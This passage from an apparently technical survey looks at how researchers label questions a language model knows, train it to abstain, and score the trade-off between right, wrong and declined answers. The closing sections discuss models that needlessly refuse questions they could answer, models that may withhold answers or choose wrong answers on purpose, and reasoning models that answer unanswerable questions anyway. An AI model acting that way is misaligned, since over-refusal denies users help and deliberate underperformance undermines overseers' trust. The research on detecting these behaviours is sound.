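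Cheng and colleagues applied their all-ten-right rule to Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, and 45% of the test questions counted as known. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example replies, to teach the model to give a fixed refusal to unknown questions. The fine-tuned model answered 28.6% of the questions correctly and 6.0% incorrectly. It declined the rest, including 19.2% of all questions that counted as known.

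Song and colleagues used the same approach for LLaVA-1.5 7B, a model that answers questions about images. They trained it on pairs of replies to prefer a right answer to a refusal for known questions, and a refusal to its own wrong answer for unknown ones. The truthful rate rose from 57.9% to 67.3% when the prompt allowed the model to decline and included two worked examples.

Their results also give a reason to doubt the labels. The sampling test labeled 60% of the test questions as known, but without worked examples, the untrained model answered only 45.8% of all the test questions correctly. So at least 14% of the questions were labeled as known even though the model didn't answer them correctly. Differences in prompts or grading might explain this, but the labels still didn't describe how the model behaved when tested.

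### What happens when the labels change

Several studies have trained models on different labels and compared the results, though none of those discussed here used labels from an answer probe.

Cheng and colleagues tried cut-offs from 0.1 to 1.0. Higher cut-offs led to more refusals and fewer right answers, while the truthful rate rose. That rise is a weak argument for a high cut-off, because at 1.0, where all ten answers must be right, a refusal counts as truthful even on a question the model gets right nine times out of ten.

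They also trained Llama 2 7B on labels made for two other models, Mistral 7B and Baichuan2 7B:

| Source of the labels | Right | Wrong | Known but declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B itself | 28.6% | 6.0% | 19.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.4% | 3.3% | 27.7% |
| Baichuan2 7B | 8.9% | 1.7% | 36.4% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the labels have to come from the model being trained. But the label sets borrowed from other models also contained more unknown questions, which encourages refusals whichever model supplied the labels. The model's own labels also aren't best for every error penalty. If a wrong answer loses 2 points, training on them yields 16.6 points per 100 questions, compared with 11.7 for Mistral's labels. Once the penalty exceeds about 3.8 points, Mistral's labels do better.

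In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024), Zhu, Ma and colleagues looked for ways to reduce unnecessary refusals, which they suspected had two causes. Questions with similar hidden states often had opposite labels, which made the difference hard to learn. Labels also became outdated, because training on other questions changed what the model could answer.

To deal with these problems, they chose training questions by preferring known questions on which the model was certain and unknown questions on which it was uncertain. They also gave the model a short round of training on questions it already answered well, and dropped unknown questions on which it then improved. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on MMLU. The last three columns apply the scoring rule above to the published percentages, in points per 100 questions.

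| Basis for the training data | Right | Wrong | c = 0.5 | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention training | 66.8% | 33.1% | 50.3 | 33.7 | 0.6 |
| Correctness | 63.9% | 21.6% | 53.1 | 42.3 | 20.7 |
| Correctness and certainty | 57.5% | 15.3% | 49.9 | 42.2 | 26.9 |
| Correctness and improvement | 62.1% | 18.4% | 52.9 | 43.7 | 25.3 |
| All three | 53.3% | 9.6% | 48.5 | 43.7 | 34.1 |

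The best choice of labels depends on the penalty for an error. Labels based on correctness alone do best when the penalty is small, and the combination of all three does best by far when it is large. On TriviaQA, the untrained model, which answered every question, beat all four trained versions at a penalty of c = 1 but did worse than all of them at c = 2.

In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024) compared labels based on whether one answer was correct with labels based on semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers disagree. They trained Llama 3 8B on 2,000 questions from each of several datasets and measured its distance from an ideal model that answers everything correctly. On unfamiliar datasets with short answers, the average distance was 0.473 with semantic entropy labels, 0.508 with correctness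 labels and 0.525 without training. With sentence-length answers, the distances were 0.406, 0.438 and 0.425 respectively, so training on correctness labels left the model further from the ideal than no training.

The comparison gives semantic entropy some advantage, because Tjandra and colleagues tried nine cut-offs for it and kept the one that worked best on separate questions, while the correctness labels had no cut-off to adjust. Choosing the cut-off also required graded answers, so the method still partly depended on an answer key.

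Zhang and colleagues had earlier compared their single-answer labels with labels based on how much ten sampled answers varied, and found that neither was consistently better. They tested three models on two benchmarks, each split into familiar and unfamiliar topics. Labels from sampling led to a better ranking of right answers above wrong ones in all six comparisons on ParaRel, a set of factual questions, but in only two of six on MMLU.

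The summary scores in these studies also have different costs of error built in. Zhu and colleagues' main score works out as

share right − share wrong × (R/W),

where R and W are the shares that the original model got right and wrong. This is the scoring rule with c = R/W. If the original model answered everything, the matching cut-off is simply its accuracy. For Llama 3 8B, that means answering only with a chance of success above 81% on ARC, a set of school science questions, but above 40% on Natural Questions. The score therefore demands more caution on the easier questions, and it is hard to think of a use that calls for this.

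The distance that Tjandra and colleagues use is

√((I² + (N − C)²) / (2N²)),

where N is the number of questions, C the number of right answers and I the number of wrong ones. Answering one more question reduces this distance on average if p is above roughly I/(I + N − C), which corresponds to c = I/(N − C). Because N − C includes all the wrong answers, c can never exceed 1. The measure is therefore unsuitable for any use in which a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

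The training method can matter more than the labels. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, trained Llama 3 8B on ParaRel with three kinds of labels and tested it on TriviaQA. Their score measures both how well the model keeps its right answers to known questions and how well it declines unknown ones. With supervised fine-tuning, the three labels gave scores between 47.3 and 49.5. On one of these three training sets, reinforcement learning raised the score from 47.7 to 65.0.

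### Why a good score doesn't confirm the labels

Most of these studies use behavioral tests to label both the training questions and the evaluation questions. A high score shows that the model or predictor has learned to reproduce the labels, but not that the labels are right, because reproducing a systematic error in them also raises the score.

Suppose a better test of knowledge would change 15 of 100 labels. Scored against the original labels, a predictor that matched the better test on every question would get 85%, while one that copied those labels, errors included, would get 100%. On the Volvo question, a knowledge head that returned 0.9 would be scored as badly wrong. Someone who trusts the answer probe might say the head had detected knowledge that the sampling test missed, but its score would be the same.

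An and Xu compared three kinds of training labels on two models. They counted a test question as known if the original model's single answer was right. On new questions from ParaRel, training on labels defined the same way gave the best score for both models. On three other question sets, each kind of label came first in two of the six comparisons. The advantage on ParaRel could mean that single answers are the best guide to knowledge, or only that training and scoring used the same definition.

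An internal test has the same problem if it measures what training directly changed. Song and colleagues made their trained model reply "I don't know" to every question and measured how probable this reply was. It was more probable for unknown questions than for known ones, and they conclude that the model had internalized the limits of its knowledge. But training had rewarded refusals on questions labeled unknown, so successful training on any learnable labels would produce this result.

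Training a head on a model's graded answers is fine if the aim is to predict how often the model will answer correctly, because the head's forecasts should match those answers. It becomes circular when researchers treat the match as evidence of what the model knows. Answer probes partly avoid this circularity because the answer key alone determines whether a candidate answer is right. But researchers still have to argue that a probe's success shows knowledge in the model.

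Researchers can avoid choosing a test by scoring the model without labels for what it knows. They need only an answer key to calculate the shares of right, wrong and declined answers, and they can combine these into one score by stating a penalty for errors. This works for deciding when a model should answer, but it doesn't measure knowledge that the model fails to express. To measure that, researchers can use invented facts, as Davidson and colleagues did, because they know which ones they taught the model.

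Labels written by people are another independent standard, but they may not measure what the model knows. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, use the entropy of a model's responses to separate questions within its knowledge from those beyond it. They tested this on three sets of questions that people had sorted into answerable and unanswerable. Averaged over the two types, entropy classified 67% to 70% of questions correctly, the best result among eight signals on every set. But a question can be answerable even if this model can't answer it, for example when it asks about an obscure fact the model never learned. One of the sets, KUQ, also supplied many of the doubtful labels in the abstention benchmark.

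### Matching the test to the use

The four main uses of known labels call for different tests:

| Use | Main test | What it misses | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding when to answer | Sampling accuracy, estimated by a trained knowledge head | Obscure facts and new kinds of question | Grading a sample of real answers |
| Building training data | Sampling accuracy, stored as a share | Facts that training could bring out | Sampling again after a short round of training |
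| Measuring stored facts | Answer probe | Whether the model can use the fact | Recall with reasoning or other help |
| Checking whether a model withholds answers | Answer probe | Why the answer doesn't appear | Sampling accuracy after removing the reason to decline |

To decide when to answer, a deployed system needs to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. A trained knowledge head can do this with little compute. Ni and colleagues reduced the amount of grading needed to train one. They trained a head to predict sampling agreement on more than 560,000 questions, then adjusted it using only 1,000 questions with graded answers. This achieved about 98% of the performance they got by grading all the questions.

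The graded questions are necessary because the model's answers agreed with one another more often than they were right. But an adjustment based on 1,000 questions can't identify every error the model repeats in all its samples, so the developer should also grade some of the system's real answers. The developer should also have the system answer some of the questions it declined, and count how many it gets right.

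The developer also has to check that the system acts on the estimate. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models show signs of recognizing unanswerable questions as they reason, but often answer them anyway.

Sampling accuracy is also the best basis for training data, as long as the samples come from the model the developer will train. A developer who stores the share of right answers, rather than a label of "known" or "unknown", can change the cut-off later without sampling again. Cheng and colleagues trained one model on the labels from all their cut-offs, with a number in each prompt to indicate how cautious the model should be. Whoever runs the model can then adjust its caution by changing the number.

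The main risk is teaching a model to decline questions that it could learn to answer. After the short round of training in Zhu and colleagues' study, Llama 3 8B improved on 69% of the MMLU questions where it had started below 0.5. On TriviaQA, the figure was only 12% with the same number of training examples. The MMLU figure probably overstates the problem, because any rise in the probability of the right option counted as an improvement. Still, it takes little work to sample again after such a round and remove questions whose labels have changed. For questions that stay unknown, multiple-choice versions can show whether the model recognizes the answer and needs practice in recalling it.

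Behavioral tests miss facts that a model has stored but rarely or never states. An answer probe can detect these facts if it beats trained scores that use only the text or the output probabilities. The case for stored knowledge is much stronger if the model also recalls the fact after reasoning, or after training on unrelated questions. For closed models, researchers can instead use Calderon and colleagues' method for finding encoded facts.

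An answer probe is the better first test of whether a model withholds answers. If a model withholds an answer every time, its outputs may look just like those of a model that doesn't know it, and sampling more answers to the same prompt won't help. But finding the answer with a probe doesn't show whether the model is declining to give it or can't recall it.

Researchers can separate these explanations by removing the reason to decline without making the fact easier to recall. For example, Epoch AI added an instruction to SimpleQA Verified that tells models to guess. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) describes two other methods for true-or-false questions. One replaces the option "Unknown" with an unrelated word, such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", to test whether the model chooses the option for its meaning. The other tells a model that has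 answered "Unknown" to choose between true and false. If the model answers correctly after such a change, it could probably have done so before. Failed recall is the better explanation if the model answers correctly only after reasoning or a hint.

Forced answers also need a correction for luck. Suppose a model declines 100 true-or-false questions and gets 75 right when it has to choose. Guessing would produce about 50 right answers, so by the formula for lucky guesses, the model knew the answers to about half of the questions it declined. If it gets only 50 right, the test provides no evidence that it was withholding anything. The model could still be choosing wrong answers on purpose, so if an answer probe ranks the right answers first, that is a reason to investigate further.
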